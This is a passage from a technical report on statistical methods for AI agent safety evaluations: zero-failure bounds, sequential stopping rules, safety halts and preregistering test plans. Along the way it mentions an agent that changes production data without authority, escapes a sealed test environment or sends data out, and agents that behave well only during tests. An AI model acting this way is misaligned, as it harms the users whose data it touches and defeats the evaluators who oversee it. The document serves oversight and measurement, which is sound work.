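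Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their analysis of the Gemini results as conditional on these assumptions, and Phuong and colleagues never claimed a limit for repeated attempts. The milestone method can greatly reduce the number of runs, but only if the evaluator can show that a failed agent starts again from nothing. For the coding agent, a fresh copy of the database is not enough if notes, passwords or open sessions survive from the last run.

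### How developers publish zeros

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate depends only on the number of independent trials, so a published result of zero failures can't be interpreted without that number. Singh audited one safety claim from each of eight AI developers, in a paper mainly about adversaries that behave well until a test is over. The search covered January 2025 to August 2026, but the selected documents all date from January to August 2025.

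Three of the claims included a count. OpenAI reported that o3-mini had no successes in 10 attempts at a task based on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of 4 reverse-engineering challenges, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges. The claims selected for Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% self-harm defect rate for Phi-4-Mini without saying how many trials it used or how it rounded the figure. Singh found no qualifying document for Mistral among 50 news posts.

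If each count came from independent trials, the upper limits at 95% confidence would be 26% for 0 out of 10, 53% for 0 out of 4 and 21% for 0 out of 13. But the units differ. OpenAI counted attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted challenges, giving the model 30 attempts at each and recording a failure only if all 30 failed. If Anthropic's result is treated as 120 independent attempts, the limit is 2.5%. If attempts at the same challenge have a correlation of 0.3, the 120 attempts are equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the limit is about 21%. Google DeepMind allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge, so readers can't do the same calculation for Gemini.

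For half of the developers in the audit, a reader could not have worked out an upper limit on the failure rate. The developers did not claim to have shown that a rate was below such a limit. The audit does not show how common bare zeros are, because Singh took each developer's earliest document that met the criteria and preferred claims with a count, and a developer that left out the denominator in one claim may give it in others.

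Properly reporting zero observed failures takes little space. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looks for tasks that agents passed illegitimately. On one benchmark, it lists violations by GPT-6 Astra in 0 of 96 passed tasks, with a 95% Wilson interval extending to 3.8%. If the coding agent's runs contain no alterations, the report should give the number of tasks, the runs per task, the assumed within-task correlation, the upper limit, and the number of alterations that limit would allow in a million runs.

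## Setting the stopping boundary

The upper limits in the previous section hold only if the evaluator chose the number of runs before seeing any results. In practice, evaluators watch the results come in, and they are tempted to add runs after a failure and to stop after a long stretch without one. Using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data is called optional stopping. It can distort both the verdict and the measured failure rate, even if the graders score every run correctly.

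### How stopping distorts results

A significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. If an analyst repeats the test at five equally spaced points as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% chance for five separate data sets because each test reuses all the earlier data.

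Extending the test after each failure raises the error rate for the coding agent too. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 runs without a failure. Suppose that after a failure the evaluator extends the test to 4,740 runs and allows one failure, then to 6,290 runs and allows two, and so on up to 10,510 runs with five failures. Each of these six tests has a 5% error rate by itself, but the agent only has to pass one, which it does 13% of the time.

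Stopping also affects the measured rate. Suppose the evaluator stops at the first failure, which comes on run N, and reports a rate of 1/N. If the true rate is p, the first failure comes on run n with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p, so the average report is

p × (1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …)

The series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … equals −ln(1 − x). With x = 1 − p, the bracket is therefore −ln p / (1 − p), and the average report is

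−p ln p / (1 − p)

At a true rate of 1%, the average reported rate is 4.7%. Early failures cause most of the excess. In one evaluation out of 100, the first run fails and the evaluator reports 100%, which alone adds one percentage point to the average.

An evaluator who stops at the r-th failure, with r at least 2, can remove the bias by reporting

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

The last run is always a failure, because the evaluator stops at the r-th failure, so the formula leaves that run out of both counts. Multiplying (r − 1)/(n − 1) by the probability that the r-th failure comes on run n gives p times the probability that the (r − 1)th failure comes on run n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the expected value of the estimate is p. If the third failure comes on run 3,000, the estimate is 2/2,999, or 0.067%, instead of 0.1%. The formula needs at least two failures, because with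 r = 1 it would give zero however soon the failure came.

### Wald's sequential test

The simplest remedy is a fixed sample, in which the evaluator completes all the planned runs whatever happens. This wastes runs if the agent is clearly good or bad. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to choose between two rates.

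After each run, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at the higher failure rate by their probability at the lower one. The evaluator chooses the higher rate if this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and the lower rate if it falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the accepted chance of wrongly choosing the higher rate and β is the accepted chance of wrongly choosing the lower one. Testing continues while the ratio is between these boundaries.

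Take rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, with both errors at 5%. The boundaries are then 19 and 1/19. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. On a logarithmic scale, a failure adds 1.609, a clean run subtracts 0.00401, and the boundaries lie at +2.944 and −2.944. A clean record therefore reaches the lower boundary after 2.944/0.00401 = 734 runs, and each failure adds about 401 clean runs to that requirement:

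| Failures so far | Clean runs needed to accept 0.1% | Accept 0.5% if the latest failure comes by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 734 | – |
| 1 | 1,136 | Never |
| 2 | 1,537 | 70 |
| 3 | 1,938 | 472 |
| 4 | 2,339 | 874 |

A fixed test needs 598 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.5%, while Wald's test needs 734 to pass an agent that never fails. But the fixed test controls only the risk of passing a bad agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of completing 598 runs without a failure, so the fixed test would reject 45% of such agents. Wald's test allows some failures and rejects about 3% of these agents. Because agents can also pass after a failure, it requires more runs from those with none to keep the risk of passing a bad agent at 5%. An agent with a rate of 0.5% has a 2.5% chance of completing 734 runs without a failure, and the rest of its 5% chance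 of passing comes from records with one or more failures.

A fixed test with both error rates at 5% would need about 1,830 runs and allow four failures. Wald's test takes about 1,150 runs on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 800 if it is 0.5%. If the true rate is about 0.25%, the average is around 1,600 and some tests run well past 1,830. The plan therefore also needs a maximum number of runs and a verdict for tests that reach it.

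Accepting the lower rate doesn't establish that the true rate is that low. An agent with a failure rate of 0.25% would be more likely than not to pass this test. The operator should therefore set the higher rate to the highest failure rate it can tolerate. If that limit is 0.1%, it could choose 0.02% as the lower rate. An agent with no failures would then pass after 3,679 runs, and each failure would add about 2,011 runs.

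*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to software agents after an update and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests that run out of trials. In an example that compares success rates of 90% and 80%, it reports that a fixed test needs 109 trials, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has become worse. But the paper's own formulas give a sequential average of about 54 in both cases, and a standard fixed test needs about 100 trials, so the saving is closer to half.

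### Group-sequential boundaries

Checking after every run is impractical in a clinical trial, where a committee may meet only every few months. Group-sequential designs allow a small number of looks and make each one stricter, so that the false alarms over all the looks add up to 5%. Pocock proposed the same threshold at every look in 1977. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a very strict threshold at first, which loosens as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the results have to reach these p-values:

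| Look | Unadjusted | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false alarms | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier, but a test that uses it needs a maximum sample about 21% larger than a fixed test's to have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the maximum sample needs to be about 3% larger.

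Both designs require the analyst to fix the number and spacing of looks in advance. Lan and DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with alpha spending. The analyst fixes the maximum sample and a function that sets how much of the 5% may be used by each stage. At each look, whenever it takes place, the analyst sets the threshold so that the total used so far matches the function. Halfway through a trial, about 0.6% has been used under a function resembling O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, and about 3.1% under one resembling Pocock's.

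These thresholds rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when only a few failures occur, but an evaluator can calculate exact probabilities and spend the 5% in the same way. Suppose the limit on the coding agent's failure rate is 0.1%, and the evaluator wants to pass the agent early if it has had no failures. Passing it after 2,995 clean runs would spend the whole 5%. An agent at the limit has only a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000 clean runs, so allowing an early pass at that point leaves most of the 5% for the final look. The final test, which allows up to two failures, then needs about 6,320 runs instead of 6,290. In return, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.02% has a 37% chance of finishing about 1,300 runs early.

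*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's approach to benchmarks for models that handle images and text, checking the results after every 100 examples. Reasons to stop include a sufficiently narrow interval, a score clearly above or below a threshold, or a low chance of finding a worthwhile difference. In 1,000 comparisons between pairs of models, the method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Part of that advantage comes from using more examples on close pairs, and some comparisons needed the full benchmark.

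### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval is designed for one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason, including running out of money. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

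One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against a hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. An e-process updates these winnings after each observation.

To test the hypothesis that the coding agent's failure rate is at least 0.1%, the evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar. They multiply it by 0.9998/0.999 after each clean run (a gain of 0.08%) and by 0.2 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.9998 + 0.0002 = 1, so the balance stays the same on average. At any higher rate, it shrinks on average. If the hypothesis is true, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach $20, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence, no matter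 how often they have checked the results.

The stake reaches $20 after 3,743 runs if none fail, and each failure requires about 2,011 more clean runs. The bet's multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test of a 0.02% failure rate against a 0.1% rate, so the bet resembles that test without the boundary for failing an agent. A bolder evaluator could stake everything on clean runs and reach $20 after 2,995 of them, but the first failure would permanently reduce the stake to zero.

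To get a confidence sequence, the evaluator places a similar bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose stakes have stayed below $20. Using 0.02% as the alternative in each bet gives these upper limits:

| Result | Fixed sample | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 3,000 runs | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 0 failures in 10,000 runs | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 2 failures in 10,000 runs | 0.063% | 0.077% |

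The limits are wider because they have to hold whenever the evaluator stops. The evaluator has to choose the bets before seeing the results they apply to, and the runs still have to be independent, or the bets have to allow for the dependence between them.

The method used to build the sequence matters a great deal for rare events. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, samples repeated answers to a question until it can classify the model's error rate as acceptable or unacceptable, or until the budget runs out and the question stays undecided. The interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

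√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of samples and δ is the permitted error. This formula ignores the fact that rare events vary less. At δ = 5%, it would take about 3.4 million clean runs to show a rate below 0.1%. Mohandas's experiments tolerate an error rate of 40%, for which the formula needs at least 17 samples even if every answer is correct. The reported average for easy questions is 9.3, so the experiments can't have followed the published formula, and the sample counts are not good evidence of savings.

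Other methods try to narrow the interval faster by choosing informative test items. *CELEUS* (2026) predicts the score for every item in a pool, which takes little compute, then uses its evaluation budget on items where the prediction is likely to be wrong. It divides each prediction error by the probability of choosing that item to correct for the uneven selection. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) predicts a new model's answers from the records of earlier models. In its preliminary tests on synthetic data, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes narrowed the confidence sequence faster than the adaptive rules did. An adaptive rule can give some questions such a small chance of being chosen that the corresponding bets have to be very cautious.

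If the coding agent's evaluator needs only one overall rate, one sequence over all the strata is enough. If tasks are drawn in proportion to real use, each result counts equally. Otherwise, the evaluator weights each result by its stratum's share of real use divided by that stratum's share of the test. A separate sequence for each stratum would let customers apply their own shares later, but Hait calculates that, in a simple symmetrical case with J strata, separate sequences make the overall interval at least √J times as wide. For the coding agent's four strata, the interval would at least double, and restoring its width would take at least four times as many runs.

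### The Bayesian view

Many Bayesian statisticians think the stopping rule should not affect the conclusion. Suppose one evaluator plans exactly 100 runs and sees one failure, on the last run. Another plans to stop at the first failure, which also comes on run 100. Their logs are identical, but the frequentist upper limit on the failure rate is 4.7% for the first evaluator and 3.0% for the second, because it also depends on results that each plan could have produced but didn't.

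A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. In both cases the probability of the log is proportional to p × (1 − p)^99, so the posterior is the same whatever the evaluator intended. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.6%.

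Frequentists reply that this freedom can be abused. Suppose an evaluator with a flat prior passes the coding agent as soon as the posterior probability of a failure rate below 0.1% reaches 95%. That happens after 2,995 runs with no failures, 4,740 with one, and so on, the same numbers as in the repeatedly extended test. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 13% of the time within 10,510 runs and, with no maximum number of runs, would be certain to pass eventually.

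A Bayesian would answer that the 95% applies to the whole range of agents in the prior, not to an agent whose failure rate is exactly 0.1%. If agents varied as the prior assumes, at most 5% of those that passed would be above the limit, whatever rule the evaluator used to stop testing. The dispute is therefore about whether the prior is credible. A flat prior gives very little weight to rates just above 0.1%. If developers improve their agents only until they seem to meet the limit, many agents will have rates close to it, and far more than 5% of those that pass could be above it.

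A Bayesian plan therefore has to fix the prior, justify it and show how the verdict would change under a more sceptical one. The decision to stop must also depend only on recorded information. If the evaluator stops because a developer privately warned them about a fault, the stop carries information that the posterior omits. A frequentist plan has to state the stopping boundary, the maximum sample size and any schedule of interim analyses. For the coding agent, a frequentist error rate is the better basis for the verdict, because customers can check it without accepting the developer's prior. The evaluator can also publish a posterior calculated from the same data.

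*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, AISI's Bayesian stopping tool. By default, it uses a 97% credible interval, a range that has a 97% posterior probability of containing the true value. Testing stops once this interval is narrower than a chosen width, or once more data barely narrow it. The tool applies this rule both to single test items and to whole groups, such as one model on one task. If the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing doesn't stop too early to observe a rare success.

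### What the reported savings are worth for rare harms

The 2026 methods report large savings, mostly compared with running a fixed number of trials or examples:

| Source | Testing stops when | Reported saving | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | Wald's test reaches a boundary | 78% of trials | Independent trials, two rates chosen in advance |
| Arviv and colleagues | The interval is within ±2.5 points | 80% of examples | Independent, roughly normal results and a preset number of looks |
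| *CELEUS* | The interval reaches a target width | 54–62% of scored items, compared with other evaluation methods | Items drawn independently from the population, each with one fixed score |
| Pilditch | The credible interval is narrower than 5 points | 57–97% of trials | Results within a group are interchangeable, items in random order |

Early stopping saves more runs when the fixed plan it is compared with includes more than it needs. In Pilditch's validation, the plan was ten repeats of each of about 200 items. The scores after early stopping differed from the full results by only 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the repeats were evidently unnecessary.

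Most of these methods aim for a precision of a few percentage points, which is too coarse for a limit of 0.1%. The lowest scores in Pilditch's main validation were around 5%, so the extra caution that applies below 1% was not triggered there and had to be tested separately. Even with that caution, and assuming a flat prior, the default settings would end a test of the coding agent after roughly 420 clean runs. *CELEUS* adds a margin for the difference between its pool of tasks and the wider population. With 10,000 tasks and half of a 5% error allowance assigned to this margin, it is ±1.5 percentage points, and reducing it to ±0.1 would take about 2.2 million tasks. The coding agent may also alter data in one run of a task and not in the next, so a task has no single fixed score.

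Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 runs without a failure. No stopping rule can reduce that number unless the evaluator brings in other evidence. For rare harms, sequential designs mainly save runs when the agent fails too often or the test allows a few failures.

### Safety halts

Testing ends at a statistical boundary once the evaluator has learned enough, but a safety halt can end it at any point because continuing might hurt someone. AISI's security team halted its July 2026 tests for that reason. Whoever sees the danger should be able to halt the tests at once, whatever the sample size.

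The plan should also distinguish events that are dangerous enough to stop testing from events that count toward the failure rate. If the coding agent deletes every table and backup in a sealed copy of the database, that is a Level 3 event, but nobody is in danger and testing can continue. If it connects to the live database or sends data out of the test environment, staff should halt all the runs, even if no data have changed. With this rule, most halts do not depend directly on the event whose rate the evaluator wants to measure.

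Halting an evaluation can bias the estimated failure rate if the evaluator discards the interrupted runs, because long runs are more likely than short ones to be in progress at any moment. With 3% of tasks impossible, and runs averaging 31.7 calls on impossible tasks and 13.9 on solvable ones, impossible tasks would account for about 6.6% of the runs in progress. Discarding interrupted runs would therefore remove too many of the tasks on which the agent has the most opportunities to cause harm.

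The log should therefore record the time and reason for the halt, the run that prompted it and the tool call that every other run had reached. The evaluator then handles the runs as follows:

- If the run that prompted the halt had already altered data, it counts as an event. Otherwise, the evaluator records the halt as its ending, as with a supervisor who stops a single run.
- The other interrupted runs are censored at the call they had reached, as long as nothing in those runs prompted the halt.
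- Runs that had not started stay on the list.

Treating the other runs as censored is valid only if they are independent of the run that caused the alarm. Bouke points out that runs with no channel between them can still be correlated through a shared environment, similar task difficulty or the model itself. If several agents had found the same way out, the runs cut short may have been about to cause harm. In that case, the evaluator can report lower and upper limits on the rate, as for runs with lost logs.

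Finishing the sample is much better. If engineers can close the leak without changing what the agent sees or can do, the evaluator resumes from the same list, reruns the interrupted tasks from the start and completes the planned number of runs. The sample size then doesn't depend on the halt, and the number of events divided by the number of runs is again a fair estimate. A rerun replaces an interrupted run only if the interrupted run had no recorded event and did not prompt the halt. If the repair changes the configuration, the later runs form a separate sample.

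Sometimes testing can't resume. Suppose the agent's first Level 3 event also breaks the seal on the test environment, ending the evaluation on run 2,000. An estimated Level 3 rate of 1/2,000 would be biased because testing stopped at the first failure, and no useful unbiased estimate exists in that case. The evaluator can still report a 95% interval of about 0.001% to 0.18%, provided that this was the planned stopping rule and the runs are independent. The 1,999 earlier runs still give a nearly unbiased rate for Level 1 events, because those events did not affect when testing stopped.

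### The coding agent's boundary

For the coding agent, a fixed sample is the best choice. The plan calls for about 10,060 runs with no more than two failures. At ten minutes each, the runs take less than two hours on 1,000 machines, so stopping early with a pass would save little time once the tasks are ready. A sequential design would make more sense if each run took days or needed a human expert to grade it.

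The evaluator may stop at the third failure without changing the error rate, because the agent can no longer pass. If the evaluation stops there, on run N, the estimated failure rate is 2/(N − 1). If it continues to the end, the estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. These formulas are exact only for independent runs, so the evaluator should simulate the stopping rule together with the three runs per task.

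Running many copies at once creates another problem, because short runs finish first. An evaluator who stops at a given moment and counts only the finished runs will miss many of the long ones. Under the plan, the evaluator therefore numbers the runs in random order before testing starts, counts failures in that order, and waits for every lower-numbered run to finish before declaring that the third failure has occurred.

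## Registering the plan and reporting departures from it

The stopping boundary completes the coding agent's plan, but outsiders have little reason to trust a plan that only the evaluator has seen. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the test. If its developer tests it ten times on fresh tasks, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once, and the developer can then publish a passing result as if it came from the only test.

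Registering a plan means depositing it, before any results exist, somewhere the evaluator can't quietly change it. The deposit gives the plan a date that doesn't depend on the evaluator's word. The plan for *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on numerical values in Norwegian law, appeared on Zenodo, a public research archive, at 16:18 UTC on 16 October 2026. The author saved the list of models to a local repository twelve minutes later, but published it only after running the models and analysing the results. Readers can check the plan's date on Zenodo, but they have to trust the author for the date of the model list.

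A digital fingerprint lets readers check whether a plan has changed since the fingerprint was made. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of language models that recommend non-existent software packages, gives the SHA-256 fingerprint of its plan, a code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Anyone can recompute the code from the published plan and check that it matches. But the team kept the plan in a private repository, so the plan's date is the team's own claim, as the paper acknowledges.

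An evaluator who wants to keep the plan secret until after the test can publish only the fingerprint, on a site that dates it, and release the plan later. If outsiders could guess everything except one number, they could try every value until the fingerprint matched, so the evaluator should add a line of random characters to the file. Secrecy also makes it easy to register ten plans and reveal only one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) mentions two defences: the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after an embargo. Depositing the sealed copy with a government institute would also work if the institute reports how many plans it holds.

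Registration doesn't freeze the plan. The evaluator may change it by adding dated entries to a log, and the original stays readable beside them.

### The coding agent's plan on one page

With the invented figures used so far, the registered plan could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The first tool call in a run that changes production data without authority, scored on a copy as if it were live; blocked attempts, near misses and safe stops have separate codes |
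| Unit of exposure | One tool call, with a script counted as one call; the headline rate is per run |
| Task distribution | Customer tasks from September 2026 with write access to production data: 3% impossible, 1% with tests that run against the production database, 2% structural changes, 94% other; random draw in these proportions, with the seed recorded |
| Model version | One dated snapshot, with fingerprints of the system prompt and scaffold |
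| Compute budget | 50 tool calls, one attempt per task, production's token limits and default reasoning effort; the agent does not see how many calls remain |
| Access mode | The customer interface and tools, with a fresh copy of the database for every run |
| Safeguards | Those that customers have, with scripted answers to approval prompts; a second set of 1,000 runs with all safeguards off, reported separately |
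| Severity rule | Level 1 if a script restores all the data within an hour, Level 2 if it takes longer, Level 3 if some data are lost; two graders judge authority, and a third person settles disputes |
| Grader check | Blind regrading of every flagged run and a sample of unflagged runs in which data changed, plus planted alterations |
| Highest tolerable rate | 0.1% of runs, at 95% confidence |
| Sample size | 3,355 tasks with three runs each (10,065 runs), assuming a within-task correlation of 0.3 |
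| Stopping boundary | A fixed sample, passed with at most two events; testing may stop at the third event in the numbered order; anyone who sees danger may halt it |
| Changes | Dated entries in a public log, with the headline result under the old and new rules |

Each row needs a longer supporting document, and a stranger should be able to carry out the evaluation from those documents alone. Before finalizing the *norregel* plan, its author had language-model agents audit a draft. The agents found a question with a wrong answer in the key, an exclusion rule that was stated only as a recommendation, hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author, and answer formats that the scoring software could not read. For the coding agent, a colleague who did not help write the plan could try the plan on a few practice runs, which would not count toward the results.

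### What published evaluations record

Few evaluations record this much detail. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026, checking whether each had recorded what the competing-hazards model requires. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of budget from failing, so a reader can't work out how many runs were still in progress at each attempt. Ninety did not report whether the agent knew its budget, and 58 did not record safe stops. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, such as a tool call or a minute of elapsed time.

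Only 26 evaluations released even partial step-by-step records, and none released everything needed to estimate all the hazards. Xu and Wu's study of office work came closest. It recorded attempted and completed forbidden calls separately and distinguished runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed, but it had no outcome code for an agent that stops safely.

The count of 79 includes papers that don't mention the distinction, so some of those teams may have the information in their records. The answers also required considerable judgement. When a second reader coded a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers, the two agreed on the attempt unit for only half of them (kappa 0.39). They agreed 87% of the time on whether an evaluation recorded safe stopping in any form (kappa 0.73), but only 73% to 77% of the time on questions such as whether it separated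 exhausted budgets from failures.

Bouke then tightened the coding rules and rechecked 550 decisions about 50 evaluations against the original materials. The final answer differed from the first reader's in 108 decisions, about one in five. The other 52 evaluations kept their original answers, so they probably contain a fair number of errors too. Six of the 102 evaluations were coded from their abstracts alone. Bouke is the audit's only author and also devised the model that determined its questions. The search was purposive, so the audit does not establish how common these gaps are among agent evaluations in general.

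The finding that no evaluation was complete is more robust than the individual counts. It holds even if every partial or undetermined answer is counted in the evaluation's favour. However, it is less serious than it sounds, because many of these benchmarks were designed only to compare models, and the risk at the tested budget can be calculated without most of the missing fields.

### Three reporting standards

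Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row per attempt. Each row identifies the task, model and run, and records whether the task was feasible, how many attempts the agent had and whether it knew that number. It also gives the attempt number and what happened, including whether an out-of-scope action took effect, whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software let it, and whether a monitor stepped in. The last row of a run records how the run ended, and every row points to the raw log. An evaluator who can't publish all this should at least publish counts of each kind of outcome for each attempt number.

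*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard with 28 criteria for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the scores. Under one criterion, developers have to state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion. For full credit, they also have to state whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that says it registered nothing can still get full credit, because the criteria are for grading the report and not the evaluation.

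The third standard relies on software to collect what others have already published. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Their framework includes registration and a protocol written before the run, but the cards have no fields for either. Reuel and colleagues leave it to registration systems to record decisions made before the run, because published results seldom mention them and forms that people must fill in by hand have rarely caught on.

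For the coding agent, these standards complement a registered plan but can't replace it, because even a complete attempt log doesn't show whether the evaluator chose the limit of two events before or after seeing two events.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In most sciences, registration works because the data don't exist yet. But an evaluator can run a released language model before registering a plan. They can try twenty wordings of the task instructions, then register a plan that uses the one that makes the agent look safest. This is similar to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

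Thomas and colleagues propose that the researcher finalise the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. An outsider must be able to tell from the rule whether any new release qualifies. The researcher must also state in the plan what happens if the model gives too many unusable answers or a vendor launches a new model family.

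They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the team assumed none were. In the other, models compared food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should be lower about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on each model and counted a configuration as hacked if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

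The protocol was registered on 25 March 2026, after being tested on earlier models. The full analysis covers 14 models from before that date and six from after it. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The registered test was small. Seven configurations had produced false effects on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterwards.

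GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say it does not affect the confirmatory analysis, although all seven configurations come from that model. The departure did not make the result look better. By their published figures, using GPT 5.3 Chat, the last model on the list, would have produced five false effects, none of which carried over to Grok 4.20.

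The size of the benefit is harder to judge. A fair coin has about a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times in 100 flips, so some of the diary "hacks" may have been luck, which would often disappear on a second try with any model. About a quarter of the false effects persisted. The protocol reliably prevents evaluators from searching the new model for a favourable configuration. Without it, they would still have that opportunity, since four of the six later models had at least one configuration that produced a false effect.

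Nobody has tested the protocol on safety evaluations. For the coding agent, the plan could name "the next snapshot from this vendor that the operator intends to deploy" instead of a current snapshot. Thomas and colleagues discard a model if more than half of its answers are invalid, but a safety test needs a stricter rule, because an agent that breaks the test software also produces invalid runs.

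### Software that enforces the plan

An evaluator can also have the software that runs the evaluation enforce the plan. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) studied whether a second model could improve the software tests that a first model had written. The program that ran the experiment would not start unless the protocol file was byte-for-byte identical to the version committed to the repository. In a second experiment, the program also required each starting set of tests to be committed before any model could build on it, and measured that set again before continuing.

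In the second check, one starting set gave a different result when the program measured it again, so the program invalidated everything built on that set and required a replacement draw, as the protocol specified. Otterson didn't have to decide whether the discrepancy mattered when the answer might have affected the results.

But a lock of this kind can only ensure that the evaluator follows the plan, including its mistakes. In the first experiment, the software cut off replies from one provider's model at 16,000 tokens and recorded the truncated replies as ordinary rejections. As a result, the other provider's model seemed to catch 217 planted bugs that the first had missed, while the first caught none that the other had missed (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵). The software did not detect the fault, which came to light in a sceptical reading of the finished analysis. After the repair, the difference fell to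 five bugs and was no longer statistically significant. But the corrected result excludes a program that accounted for 185 of the original 217 bugs, because Otterson never managed to complete a valid rerun on it.

The coding agent's launch script can compare the fingerprints of the plan, system prompt, scaffold and task list with the registered ones before every run. It should also stop if a response contains the wrong model identifier.

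### Objections to fixed plans

A fixed plan can lead evaluators to look only for failures they already expect. AISI had not planned to count unsanctioned actions in July 2026, and a test that counted only planned outcomes might have missed them. Open-ended studies such as *Agents of Chaos*, one of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, are better suited to finding new failures. But Bouke found that it had no budget that could serve as exposure, and judged that its records would need relabelling even to estimate the hazard of out-of-scope effects. These limitations are acceptable in a study meant to discover failures.

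Using the same runs to discover failures and estimate their rates biases the estimates. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible kinds of failure, each with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 runs. In 10,000 runs, about 95 kinds will appear at least once, and each of those will have a measured rate of at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. The other 905 or so will have a measured rate of zero. The evaluator of the coding agent should therefore explore freely before registering the plan, add any new failures to it, and estimate their rates from fresh runs.

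Most of a plan can be reused when the model changes, which answers another objection, that models change faster than anyone can write plans. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next eligible model. But a new snapshot changes only one row of the coding agent's plan. The task distribution, severity rule and stopping boundary can stay the same, and the runs take little time. The results for the old version do expire, but they would expire without a plan too.

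The most serious worry is that a developer could train its agent on a published plan. This does some good if the agent learns never to alter production data without authority, but the measured failure rate will be too low if it learns to behave well only on the 3,355 test tasks. The evaluator can publish the rules but keep the tasks secret, giving the task list to a third party and publishing only its cryptographic hash. McCaslin and colleagues accept a similar arrangement for sensitive details, provided that an independent body confirms it has seen them. However, a developer that hosts the model can read the tasks as the model receives them, so the next evaluation needs a new sample of tasks.

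### Handling departures

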